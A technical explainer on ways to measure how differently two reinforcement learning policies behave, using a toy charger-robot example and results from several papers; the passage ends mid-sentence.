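# Behavioural distance measures for deciding when two policies count as distinct

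## What it means for two policies to differ

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a reward signal scores the results, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to raise its score. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Many tasks have more than one good policy, and a behavioural distance measure quantifies how differently two policies behave. Researchers use such measures to collect varied solutions to one task, to check whether repeated training gives repeatable behaviour, and to keep a new policy close to a trusted one, and they eventually have to decide whether two policies count as the same.

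Two policies can both score highly and still behave differently. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated running cheetah in several independent runs of one algorithm. Starting from the same position, one policy set off with a small hop, another walked at first, and another made a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump. Across the study's 18 control tasks, ordinary training gave high scores but very large differences in behaviour between runs.

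Different seeds (the random numbers that start a training run) need not give different solutions, though. In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) trained sets of four football-playing policies by repeating the training with new seeds, then sorted the policies by the route the ball took between players. Each set of four had on average 2.7 distinct routes in a drill with three attackers against one defender, 2.0 from a corner kick and 1.7 in a counter-attack. Sorting the policies by another feature, such as running speed, would have given different counts.

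Whether two policies count as distinct can matter a good deal once they leave the simulator. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some robot policies for inserting a peg learned to turn it by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but needed precise timing and was prone to fail on the real robot. The researchers chose among policies trained with different random seeds by adding noise to the actions and seeing which policy still succeeded.

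### A robot with two chargers

In a small example, a robot starts in a hall with a room on either side and a charger in each room. The state is the robot's location: the hall, the left room or the right room. In the hall, its actions are to go left or go right. In a room, it can stay or leave, and leaving takes it back to the hall. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins in a room and 0 for each step it begins in the hall.

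One pass through the task from the start is an episode, and its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory: hall, go left, left room, stay, left room, stay, and so on. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and here it is 0.9. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite when the task has no end, and is equivalent to assuming that the interaction stops with probability 1 − γ at each step.

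We can compare four policies. Left goes left from the hall and stays in whichever room it is in. Right goes right from the hall and also stays. Coin picks a side with equal probability and stays. Shuttle goes left, leaves at once, and repeats this forever. Left, Right and Coin get no reward on the first step and collect it on every later one, so all three have the same expected return, 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Shuttle gets a reward only on every other step, so its return is about 4.7.

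### Four things one can compare

The most direct way to compare two policies is to compare their action probabilities in each state. Left and Right have the same probabilities in both rooms and differ only in the hall, so they differ little by this measure, even though they are never in the same place again after the first step. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder et al., 2019) starts from the premise that policies that act alike locally can behave very differently overall.

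One can instead compare where the policies spend their time. The state-action occupancy measure records this, and its definition is

d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where the sum runs over all time steps t = 0, 1, 2, … and P(s_t = s, a_t = a) is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. The weights (1−γ)γ^t add up to 1, so d is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. It gives the chance of catching the robot in a given pair if one stops the clock at a random moment, with early moments likelier than late ones.

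Under Left, the robot is in the hall at step 0 and goes left, which contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. At every later step it is in the left room and stays, and together these steps contribute 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9. All other pairs get zero. Under Shuttle, the robot is in the hall at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the hall's share is 0.1 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + …) = 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and the left room gets the remaining 0.47.

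| Policy | Hall, go left | Hall, go right | Left room, stay | Left room, leave | Right room, stay | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Right | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Coin | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 9 |
| Shuttle | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 4.7 |

The flow equations in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) provide a check on these figures. The share of time in a state equals (1−γ) times the probability of starting there plus γ times the share that flows in from elsewhere. For Shuttle in the hall, that is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.47, which gives 0.53 again, allowing for rounding. The return can also be calculated from the table, because it is the average reward under the occupancy measure, up to the factor 1−γ (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024, *Correlated Proxies*). Left, Right and Coin all put 0.9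 of their weight on rewarded pairs, so they have the same return regardless of which rewarded pairs they use.

We can also compare whole trajectories. Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, define the difference between two policies as a difference between the distributions of trajectories they produce. Left always produces the same trajectory, while Coin produces each of two trajectories half the time.

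Trajectories are long, and most of their detail may be of no interest, so many researchers compare summaries instead. Pacchiano and colleagues list several possible summaries, including the final state, the sequence of actions and the total reward. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a behaviour descriptor, a short vector of chosen signals, summed over the steps of an episode and averaged over episodes. The user picks the signals and so decides what can count as a difference. The paper's example of a task with several solutions is a humanoid that can move forward by walking, hopping or dragging itself. A descriptor that recorded how long each foot touches the ground would separate walking from hopping, but one that recorded only the distance covered might not. Total reward is the extreme case,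 since it cannot distinguish between equally good policies.

Two policies in the same environment have equal occupancy measures exactly when they have the same action probabilities in every state they visit, and exactly when their trajectories have the same distribution. This holds because a policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state, and dividing d(s,a) by the total for state s recovers them. For Coin in the hall, this gives 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. The action probabilities and the environment together determine the distribution of trajectories. When two policies do differ, the three comparisons measure the size of the difference differently. Comparisons of summaries or of states alone can miss differences, because different trajectories can share a summary and different actions can lead to the same states.

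The division breaks down in states that a policy never reaches. Suppose a variant of Left would leave the right room if it were ever there. It never is, so it has the same occupancy measure as Left. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) calls such pairs "occupancy equivalent". The two policies are different rules, but they produce the same behaviour in this building and from this starting point. If the robot started in the right room, Left would stay and the variant would leave.

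### The choices behind a verdict of "distinct"

To call two policies distinct, we therefore need a measure, a set of reference states or environments to apply it to, and a threshold above which the difference counts. Fu and colleagues' problem statement includes all three. They look for a set of policies with the highest total return, subject to every pair being at least δ apart under a measure D. When D compares actions, it averages over states with weights q.

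The weights on the reference states can matter as much as the measure. One measure is the gap between two policies' probabilities for an action, averaged over the reference states. Left and Right have a gap of 1 in the hall and 0 in the rooms, so their distance is 1 with all the weight on the hall and 1/3 with equal weight on the three states. Hussing and colleagues weight states by their average occupancy under the policies that the training algorithm produces. If it produces Left and Right equally often, the hall has a weight of 0.1, and the distance falls to 0.1. Raising γ to 0.99 cuts the distance to 0.01, even though the policies are the same.

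Hussing and colleagues' weighting concentrates on situations that actually occur, but they point out that it can differ between algorithms, so two algorithms may be tested on different situations. Pacchiano and colleagues let the user choose a "probe" distribution of states independently of the policies. If it covers only the states the user cares about, a distance of zero means that the policies act alike in those states, but they may differ elsewhere. For comparisons of trajectories or occupancy measures, the equivalent choice is which environment to run the policies in and where to start them.

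The threshold then turns distances into a count. In the hall, Coin is 0.5 from both Left and Right, which are 1 apart. A threshold of 0.4 gives three distinct policies, and a threshold of 1 gives one. A threshold of 0.7 is awkward because Coin counts as the same as both Left and Right, but Left and Right count as distinct.

### Divergences and metrics

A divergence only has to be zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the most common one in reinforcement learning, is 0.69 from Left to Coin in the hall and infinite from Coin to Left, so whether two policies count as distinct can depend on which comes first. A metric must also be symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The gap in the hall is a metric on action distributions.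 Its square is symmetric but violates the triangle inequality, because its values for the three pairs are 0.25, 0.25 and 1, and 1 is more than 0.25 + 0.25.

"Identical" here refers to the objects the metric compares. A metric on occupancy measures gives a distance of zero between Left and its variant because they have the same occupancy measure, although the two are different rules.

The triangle inequality matters only when there are more than two policies. A hundred policies form 4,950 pairs, and the natural shortcut is to compare each policy with a few representatives. Even with a metric, two policies that each count as the same as a third may not count as the same as each other, as the Coin example shows. But the triangle inequality limits how far apart they can be. If both are within 0.7 of Coin, they are at most 1.4 apart. Without the inequality, two policies close to the same representative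 could be any distance from each other.

Fu and colleagues use the triangle inequality in a proof about searching for diverse policies. A search can train a whole set jointly, with every pair at least δ apart, or train one policy at a time, with each new policy at least δ/2 from those already found. The sequential search takes less computation, and they prove that, if D is a metric, its total return is at least as high as that of the best joint set. Suppose its total were lower. Then at some step N the sequential search found a policy with a lower return than each of N policies in the joint set. Those N policies must have been excluded because each was less than δ/2 from one of the N − 1 policies already found. At least two of them must therefore have been that close to the same policy, and by the triangle inequality those two are less than δ apart, which the joint set does not allow. If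 D violates the triangle inequality, this last step fails and the proof no longer guarantees the result.

### Objective and motor style

People who ask whether two runs found the same solution often have a particular kind of difference in mind. Two policies can differ in objective, which is what their behaviour is directed at, as shown by the outcomes they bring about when circumstances change. They can also differ in motor style, which is how they reach the same outcome, such as their gait, timing or route.

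Two walking robots differ in motor style if one strides to a target and the other hops to it. Their joint movements differ at nearly every moment, but both reach the target, even when someone moves it. Before applying the definition, one has to say which outcomes matter. Left and Right differ only in route if the outcome is "on a charger", but they differ in outcome if it is "in the left room". Changed outcomes are also evidence about a policy's objective only while the policy remains competent. The policy that drops and regrasps its peg may leave the peg on the table when it runs on a real robot, but nobody would conclude that its objective was something other than getting the peg into the hole.

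Two policies can have different objectives and still behave identically in training. In the simplest training setup in Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each maze holds a single object of fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and the agent earns 1 for reaching it and loses 0.1 for every other step. One agent trained this way might head for crosses of any colour, and another for red things of any shape. Because the only object in the training mazes is a red cross, the two agents can take exactly the same steps in every maze. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, they would go to different objects. Brown and Young ran tests of this kind on trained agents, with 100 episodes for each pair of objects, and found that shape tended to guide the agents' choices more strongly than colour.

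## Comparing the actions two policies choose in the same state

To compare two policies by their actions, one measures how far apart their action distributions are in each reference state and takes the average:

D(π, π′) = E_{s~q}[ d(π(·|s), π′(·|s)) ].

Here π(·|s) is the action distribution of policy π in state s, d is a distance or divergence between two action distributions, and E_{s~q} is the average over states, weighted by q.

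### Measures for a finite set of actions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to p′ is

KL(p‖p′) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / p′(a) ),

where the sum runs over the actions a. It is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, over actions that p picks. If p ever takes an action that p′ never takes, it is infinite.

Cross-entropy is −Σ p(a) log p′(a). Estimating it requires only a sample of actions from the first policy, so it also works when those actions come from a person or an old log and their probabilities are unknown. It equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of p, which measures how random p is. A random policy therefore has a positive cross-entropy with itself, so cross-entropy is not a divergence.

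Total variation is half the sum, over all actions, of the absolute differences between the probabilities the two policies assign to each action. It lies between 0 and 1. In the robot example, it is the gap between the two policies' action probabilities in the hall.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(p′‖m), where m = (p + p′)/2 is the mixture of the two distributions. The mixture gives some probability to every action that either policy might take, so the divergence is always finite and never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69). It also never exceeds the total variation, and *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) uses this bound to relate the two measures. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) extends the idea to a population by averaging the KL divergence from each policy to the population's mean action distribution.

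For the robot in the hall, the four measures give these values:

| From – to | KL | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin – Coin | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Left – Coin | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Coin – Left | ∞ | ∞ | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Left – Right | ∞ | ∞ | 0.69 | 1 |

Under cross-entropy, Coin is as far from itself as Left is from Coin. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric but violates the triangle inequality, since 0.22 + 0.22 is less than 0.69. Its square root is a metric, with values of 0.46, 0.46 and 0.83. For discrete actions, *Graph-SND* (Ray, 2026) suggests either this square root or total variation, because both are bounded metrics.

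Some training methods apply a bounded function to the KL divergence instead of replacing it. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes one called ADAP, which minimises the average of exp(−KL) over states and pairs of policies. An infinite divergence in one state then adds zero to the average, so it cannot outweigh all the other states.

### Continuous actions

A robot's action is often a number, such as a speed or a motor torque, and its policy usually gives a Gaussian distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Suppose that in some state policy A has a mean speed of 1 metre per second and policy B a mean of 2, and that B's standard deviation is twice A's. The KL divergence is

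KL(A‖B) = log(σ_B/σ_A) + (σ_A² + (μ_A − μ_B)²) / (2σ_B²) − 1/2.

The Wasserstein-2 distance, or W2, is based on the cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other. It squares the distances moved, averages them under the cheapest plan and takes the square root. For two Gaussians in one dimension it comes to

W2(A, B) = √( (μ_A − μ_B)² + (σ_A − σ_B)² ).

With several action dimensions, the squared distance is ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + tr(Σ_A + Σ_B − 2(Σ_A^½ Σ_B Σ_A^½)^½), where the Σ are covariance matrices and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the covariances are equal, the trace term is zero and the distance is just the distance between the means. Total variation has no simple formula when the standard deviations differ, but one can calculate it from the points where the two density curves cross.

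| Standard deviations of A and B | KL from A to B | Total variation | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 12.8 | 0.999 | 1.005 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 1,250 | 1.000 | 1.00005 |

Each policy's mean speed is the same in every row. As both distributions narrow, the KL divergence grows without bound, total variation reaches its maximum, and W2 approaches 1, the distance between the means. Policies often concentrate their probability near the mean, so Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) prefer W2 in *System Neural Diversity*. A KL threshold set early in training could later count two policies as distinct only because both distributions had narrowed.

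KL and total variation depend on how much the distributions overlap, while W2 depends on how far apart they are. Suppose we divide the means and standard deviations in the middle row by ten, so that the means differ by 0.1 and the standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.02. KL and total variation stay at 12.8 and 0.999, but W2 falls to 0.1. W2 therefore depends on the units. Measuring speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second makes it a hundred times as large, and for a robot with both wheels and an arm, we need some rule for weighing a metre per second of wheel speed against a newton-metre of arm torque.

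Actuators also have limits, and many policies keep actions within them by passing the sampled number through tanh, which maps it to between −1 and 1. The result is no longer Gaussian. As Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026) note in *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the closed form then gives only an upper bound on the distance between the executed actions. The bound can be very loose near the limits. For example, tanh reduces the distance between commands of 3 and 6 from 3 to 0.005. For commands of 0 and 1, the distance falls only from 1 to 0.76.

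### From single actions to whole trajectories

A comparison of single actions seems to ignore everything that happens next. For the KL divergence, though, there is an exact link between single actions and whole trajectories, the chain rule. The probability of a trajectory τ under policy π is a product of three kinds of factor: the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state:

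P_π(τ) = P(s₀) Π π(a_t|s_t) P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t).

The KL divergence between the trajectory distributions of π and π′ is the average of log(P_π(τ)/P_π′(τ)) over trajectories τ that π produces.

1. Write out the ratio. Both policies start in the same way and act in the same environment, so the starting probability and all the next-state probabilities appear above and below the line and cancel. What remains is Σ log( π(a_t|s_t) / π′(a_t|s_t) ), with one term for each step.

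2. Take a single step t and hold fixed everything that has happened so far. The only thing left to average over is the next action, which π picks. The average is Σ π(a|s_t) log( π(a|s_t) / π′(a|s_t) ), and this is the KL divergence between the two action distributions in state s_t.

3. Average over the histories that π reaches by step t, and add up the steps:

KL(P_π‖P_π′) = E_π[ Σ KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ π′(·|s_t) ) ].

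The KL divergence between two policies' trajectory distributions is the expected sum of the per-step KL divergences between their action distributions, taken over the states the first policy visits. Computing it doesn't require a model of the environment. If the policies have memory, the same result holds with the whole history in place of the state.

As a check, we can compare Shuttle with a policy that also leaves each room at once but picks a side at random on each visit to the hall. In 100 steps, Shuttle is in the hall 50 times. Each visit contributes log 2, or 0.693, and the rooms contribute nothing, so the total is 34.7. We can also calculate this directly. The random policy goes left 50 times in a row with probability 1/2⁵⁰, and the negative logarithm of that is 34.7.

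### Reference states from elsewhere

The chain rule requires the reference states to be the ones the first policy visits. Researchers often use states from a shared buffer of past experience, a uniform random sample or another agent's logs instead, so that they don't have to run every policy again. The measure then no longer equals the trajectory divergence and can overestimate or underestimate it.

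Two pairs of policies from the charger example show this. The first is Left and its variant, which would leave the right room if it were ever there. The second is Right and a right-hand version of Shuttle, which goes right from the hall and leaves the right room at once. In both pairs, the policies choose different actions only in the right room, where one stays and the other leaves. Yet the first two policies always behave identically, while the second two behave very differently, with returns of 9 and 4.7. The table gives the average total variation for each pair.

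| Reference states | Left and its variant | Right and right-hand Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| States the first policy visits | 0 | 0.9 |
| All three states equally | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Left's logs | 0 | 0 |
| Right's logs | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Any fixed set of reference states gives the two pairs the same distance. Right's logs make two identical behaviours look distinct, and Left's logs make two very different behaviours look the same. The pairs get different distances only when the reference states come from the policies being compared.

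Sampling states uniformly at random causes another problem when the policies are neural networks, because a network produces an output for any input, even one unlike anything in its training. Bettini and colleagues warn that policies may have "undefined behavior" on such observations, so they run the agents and pool everything the agents observe to get the reference observations. Pooling makes the distance between two policies depend on which other policies contribute to the pool. With only Left and its variant in the pool, the distance between them is 0. If Right is added with equal weight, the right room gets 0.3 of the total weight and the distance between Left and its variant rises to 0.3, though neither policy has changed.

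The choice also affects whether D is a metric. Büchi and colleagues prove that the average W2 is a metric if any two different policies differ on at least one reference observation.

### Agent Behavior Maps

*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested how much borrowed reference states distort comparisons in practice, using agents built from large language models. Measuring the trajectory KL divergence directly requires running every agent and having each one score every other agent's trajectories. The study instead collects one set of reference trajectories and never runs a new agent. The researchers give the agent each recorded history and note the log-probability it assigns to the next recorded action. They subtract the agent's average from these values and use the results as its coordinates on a map. The distance between two agents is the Euclidean distance between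 their coordinates, scaled for the number of recorded steps.

This works because, for two nearly equal distributions, the KL divergence is about half the average squared log ratio of their probabilities. If one policy chooses evenly between two actions and another chooses them 52% and 48% of the time, both quantities are 0.00080. The approximation fails when the distributions are far apart. If the second policy instead chooses the actions 99% and 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 1.61, while half the average squared log ratio is 3.94.

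Fujikawa and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. One term in the bound, λT_max ε²/2, comes from the borrowed reference states. Here λ is the largest total variation between the reference trajectories and either agent's own, T_max is the length of the longest episode, and ε is the largest log ratio between the agents' probabilities for an action. The true divergence cannot exceed T_max ε²/2, so when λ is 0.2, this term allows an error of up to a fifth of that limit. The term grows with episode length because the mismatch at each step accumulates.

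To test the map, the researchers ran eight language models on 988 household tasks in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld and measured the trajectory KL divergence directly for all 28 pairs. The map distances put the pairs in almost the same order, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would be identical order), but overestimated the divergence by a median factor of 7.5. This factor stayed between 7.5 and 7.6 as the number of reference trajectories varied from 100 to 3,200, so the error comes from the approximation rather than the sampling.

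These reference trajectories came from a pool of all eight models, which is a favourable case. When the researchers used trajectories from only two of the eight and scored the actions slightly differently, the rank correlation fell to 0.88. This is still high, which suggests that another agent's logs can be used for ranking when the agents attempt the same tasks.

A second experiment placed 100 models on a map and ran each on new tasks. The action sequences of each model's five nearest neighbours on the map were 0.88 standard deviations closer to its own than average. The figure was 0.65 for the five models nearest in success rate and 0.40 for the five nearest in size. So the map contains information about behaviour that success rates alone do not provide. However, the similarity faded with distance and reached the average by about the thirtieth neighbour.

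The map shows which of two agents is closer to a third, but this is not enough to decide whether two agents are distinct, because a threshold in units of KL divergence cannot be applied to the map distances. The map also misses differences in situations that the reference trajectories never enter, as Left's logs did in the charger example. Each model attempted each new task only once, so the results do not show how much of the difference between neighbours was ordinary variation between runs. The method needs log-probabilities for a given text, so it works only with models that provide them.

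### One disagreement, and small ones that add up

Suppose two deterministic policies agree in 999 of 1,000 equally weighted states. Their average total variation is 0.001, but their KL divergence is infinite, just as it would be if they disagreed everywhere. Giving every action a small minimum probability makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends on the minimum. With two actions, a single disagreement contributes 4.5 if the minimum is 0.01 and 13.8 if it is one in a million.

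The Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite, but it has a similar problem when applied to whole trajectories. Two deterministic policies that differ in a single action never produce the same trajectory, so the divergence is already at its maximum of 0.69. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, raise this problem and propose a discounted form. They needed a varied population of practice partners to train agents that can cooperate with unfamiliar ones. If tiny variations could maximise the measure, optimising it would not encourage larger differences in behaviour.

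Their solution focuses on one step at a time and discounts the actions around it. For policy i and step t, they define

δ_{i,t}(τ) = Π π_i(a_t′|s_t′)^(γ^|t−t′|),

where the product runs over all the steps t′ of the trajectory. This γ is not the discount on rewards. It sets how much an action counts when it is some steps away from t. The measure is then the average of log(δ_{i,t}/δ̄_t) over the policies, their trajectories and the steps, where δ̄_t is the mean of δ_{i,t} over the policies. With γ = 1 every action counts fully at every step, and the result is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between whole trajectories. With γ = 0 only the action at step t counts.

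For two deterministic policies whose 100-step episodes differ in one action with no lasting effect, the measure is 0.69 with γ = 1 and 0.0069 with γ = 0. Values in between help only if each policy gives the other's action some probability, because zero to any positive power is still zero. If that probability is 0.01 and γ = 0.5, the factor from the differing action is 0.01 at the step itself and 0.87 five steps away, so the difference has little effect on distant steps. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) still trains its populations with this objective.

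The opposite problem arises when small differences at each step add up to a large difference in behaviour. Suppose a policy called Restless matches Left except that it leaves the left room with probability 0.01 at each step. The total variation between the two policies in that room is 0.01, which most thresholds would ignore, but over 100 steps there Restless has a 63% chance of leaving at least once. An average over states hides this effect, whereas the chain rule captures it by adding up the KL divergence at each step. Each step contributes about 0.01, so the KL divergence from Left to Restless over those 100 steps is about 1.

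However, even the sum does not measure how much the difference matters. Left never leaves the room, so its histories contain nothing about what happens outside. The divergence from Left to Restless would be the same whether leaving delayed the robot by two steps or sent it down a staircase. The cancellation that makes the chain rule convenient also removes the consequences of the differing action from the comparison.

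### System Neural Diversity and redundant actions

The best-developed measure in this family for continuous actions is System Neural Diversity, which Bettini and colleagues designed for teams of robots that learn together. It averages the W2 distance between two agents' action distributions over the pooled observations, then averages the result over all pairs of agents.

In one test, agents had to move to goals on a two-dimensional plane, and each saw the positions of all the goals. When agents shared a goal, the distance between their policies fell towards zero. When every agent had its own goal, the team's average distance was 1.51 for two agents and 1.43 for eight, so it barely depended on team size. With two goals split between the agents, the average fell from 1.49 for two agents to 0.81 for eight, because more of the pairs shared a goal. The average describes a team's spread but doesn't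 count its distinct policies, since a few large distances can give the same average as many small ones. Ray found that with 100 agents, which form 4,950 pairs, the average over a random tenth of the pairs tracked the full average throughout training and took about a tenth of the computation.

The measure can also detect differences that don't show up in the reward. In another task, two simulated robots flew in formation, and one could shield the other from the wind. During training, the researchers switched a headwind on, off and on again. After they switched it off, robots with separate policies scored the same as they had before the wind, but their diversity was higher because they had kept the shielding formation. When the wind returned, they reached the top reward at once.

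Two policies can choose opposite actions that have the same effect. In one rowing task, four agents sit on the two sides of a boat, and each applies a force between −1 and 1 to turn it. The same force turns the boat in opposite directions depending on the side, and the agents do not observe which side they are on. To steer well, agents on opposite sides must therefore push in opposite directions. This puts them at a W2 distance of 2, the largest possible value, even though all four are turning the boat the same way. The distance reflects a real difference in one sense, because agents from opposite sides that swapped seats would turn the boat the wrong way, but it is misleading as a measure of what each agent contributes to the boat's motion.

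Even that defence fails when actions are fully redundant. Suppose the charger robot had two buttons that both move it left, and one policy always pressed the first while another always pressed the second. In the hall, the policies would have a total variation of 1 and an infinite KL divergence, although they would visit exactly the same states. Their W2 distance would depend on how the designer numbered the buttons. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* describes a similar problem in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, where players can complete the same job by many routes. Statistical divergences count these routes as diversity, although the differences are irrelevant to the task.

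The problem becomes more serious when a training method uses the distance as a target. *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) builds each agent's policy from a shared part and an individual part, and rescales the individual parts until the team's diversity equals a chosen value. Büchi and colleagues extend this to agents that change roles during an episode by measuring the diversity of the available behaviours, regardless of which agent performs them. Their method fixes the total diversity, and the reward determines where the differences occur. They concede that this still allows "wasted diversity" when actuation is redundant, because different actions can then produce similar movements.

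The evidence that the measured diversity affects behaviour is mixed. In a flocking task, the robots spread out as the diversity target rose and drew together as it fell, so changing the distance between actions visibly changed their behaviour. In two other tasks, the team kept completing its job over a roughly hundredfold range of targets. This could be because the method is robust or because much of the added diversity made no difference to the outcome, and completion rates are not enough to tell which.

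Büchi and colleagues suggest extending the measure to the states that policies visit or to whole trajectories. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) had already moved in this direction with simulated household robots. It contrasts its objective with that of Lupu and colleagues, which rewards differences between action distributions. Its own objective rewards a population when each policy can be identified from the states it produces, so pressing a different button with the same effect earns no reward.

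## Comparing the states two policies visit

Distances between occupancy measures compare policies by how often they visit each state, so they can ignore differences between actions that have the same effect, such as pressing either of two buttons that both move a robot left. Because an occupancy measure is a probability distribution, most distances used for action distributions also work here.

### Five distances

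Let d and d′ be the state-action occupancy measures of two policies. Total variation, TV(d, d′), and the KL divergence, KL(d‖d′), have the same formulas as for action distributions, with sums over state-action pairs instead of actions. Total variation is now the share of its time that one policy would have to spend differently to match the other. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(d‖d′) = Σ d(s,a)² / d′(s,a) − 1.

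The chi-squared divergence is the average, over the first policy's visits, of the ratio of the first policy's occupancy to the second's, minus 1. The KL divergence averages the natural log of that ratio instead. If the first policy visits a state-action pair 100 times as often as the second, each of those visits counts as 4.6 in the KL average and 99 in the chi-squared average.

The chi-squared divergence also indicates how well data from one policy can be used to evaluate the other. Multiplying each reward recorded in the second policy's episodes by the ratio d/d′ gives an estimate of the first policy's return. *Statistical Analysis of Policy Space Compression Problem* (Molaei, Restelli and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that the variance of these ratios is the chi-squared divergence. When the divergence is large, a few visits with very large ratios dominate the estimate.

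The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) takes into account how similar different state-action pairs are. It uses a kernel k(x,y), a similarity score that is often 1 for identical pairs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its square is

MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] − 2E[k(x,y)] + E[k(y,y′)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from d, and y and y′ are independent draws from d′. The MMD is large when each policy's visits resemble one another more than they resemble the other policy's visits.

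The last distance uses features, numbers that describe each state-action pair, such as a robot's height or speed. If φ(s,a) is the vector of features, a policy's successor features are ψ = Σ d(s,a) φ(s,a). Dividing ψ by 1−γ gives the expected discounted feature counts, the expected total of each feature over an episode with later steps discounted. The distance between two policies is the Euclidean distance between their successor features, ‖ψ − ψ′‖.

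The table below gives the distances from Left for the charger robot, with γ = 0.9. The MMD column uses the strictest kernel, which is 1 for identical pairs and 0 for all others. The last column uses a single feature, which is 1 when the robot is in a room and 0 in the hall.

| From – to | Total variation | KL | Chi-squared | MMD | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left – Coin | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
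| Left – Right | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | 1.28 | 0 |
| Left – Shuttle | 0.9 | ∞ | ∞ | 1.10 | 0.43 |

Left and Right choose different actions in only one state, but their total variation is now at its maximum. The successor-feature distance between them is zero because the feature doesn't record which room the robot is in. With a separate feature for each room, the distance would be 1.27.

### Estimating the distances from episodes

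In a small environment, one can run each policy and count its visits, weighting a visit at step t by γ^t. One can also learn the environment's transition probabilities and calculate every policy's occupancy from them. For this second method, Molaei and colleagues show that a number of samples proportional to |S|²|A|γ²/((1−γ)²σ²) is sufficient, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and σ is the tolerated error in total variation. Doubling the number of states or halving the tolerated error multiplies this number by four, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 120.

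In a continuous environment, a policy almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so counting visits to each state fails. One remedy is to divide the space into bins and count visits to each bin. The MMD and the successor-feature distance don't need bins, because the MMD uses the average of a kernel over pairs of sampled visits, and the successor-feature distance uses the average of the features over individual visits.

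KL and chi-squared require the ratio d/d′, which a neural network can learn by trying to tell the two policies' visits apart. This network, called a discriminator, outputs a number f for each state-action pair. Training minimises

E_d[ log(1 + e^(−f)) ] + E_d′[ log(1 + e^f) ],

which pushes f up on the first policy's visits and down on the second's. For a pair that the two policies visit with probabilities p and q, the loss is p log(1 + e^(−f)) + q log(1 + e^f). Setting its derivative to zero gives e^f = p/q, so a perfectly trained discriminator outputs the log of the density ratio. Averaging f over the first policy's visits then gives the KL divergence, and averaging e^f − 1 gives the chi-squared divergence. For Left and Coin, f would be log 2 on everything Left does, which gives 0.69 and 1, as in the table.

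Laidlaw and colleagues plotted a discriminator's output against the exact log ratio in a simulator of blood glucose control and found a close match. They had to limit the discriminator's effect on training and drop the top and bottom 1% of values, because the exponential can make a few errors enormous. The method is also unreliable when one policy visits states the other never visits. The true divergence is then infinite, but the network gives a finite estimate that depends on how long it trained.

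*Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each policy with the pooled visits of a population. It fits mixtures of Gaussian distributions to the visited states and uses samples from them to estimate the KL divergence. If the pool contains M policies in equal shares, its density at any state is at least 1/M of each member's density, so no member's divergence from the pool can exceed log M. This avoids infinite values, but it also means that even a very unusual policy can't score above about 2.3 in a pool of ten.

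### The largest difference in return

Total variation, the MMD and the successor-feature distance can each be read as a difference in return. Since return is average reward under the occupancy measure, divided by 1−γ, the gap between two policies' returns for any reward function r is

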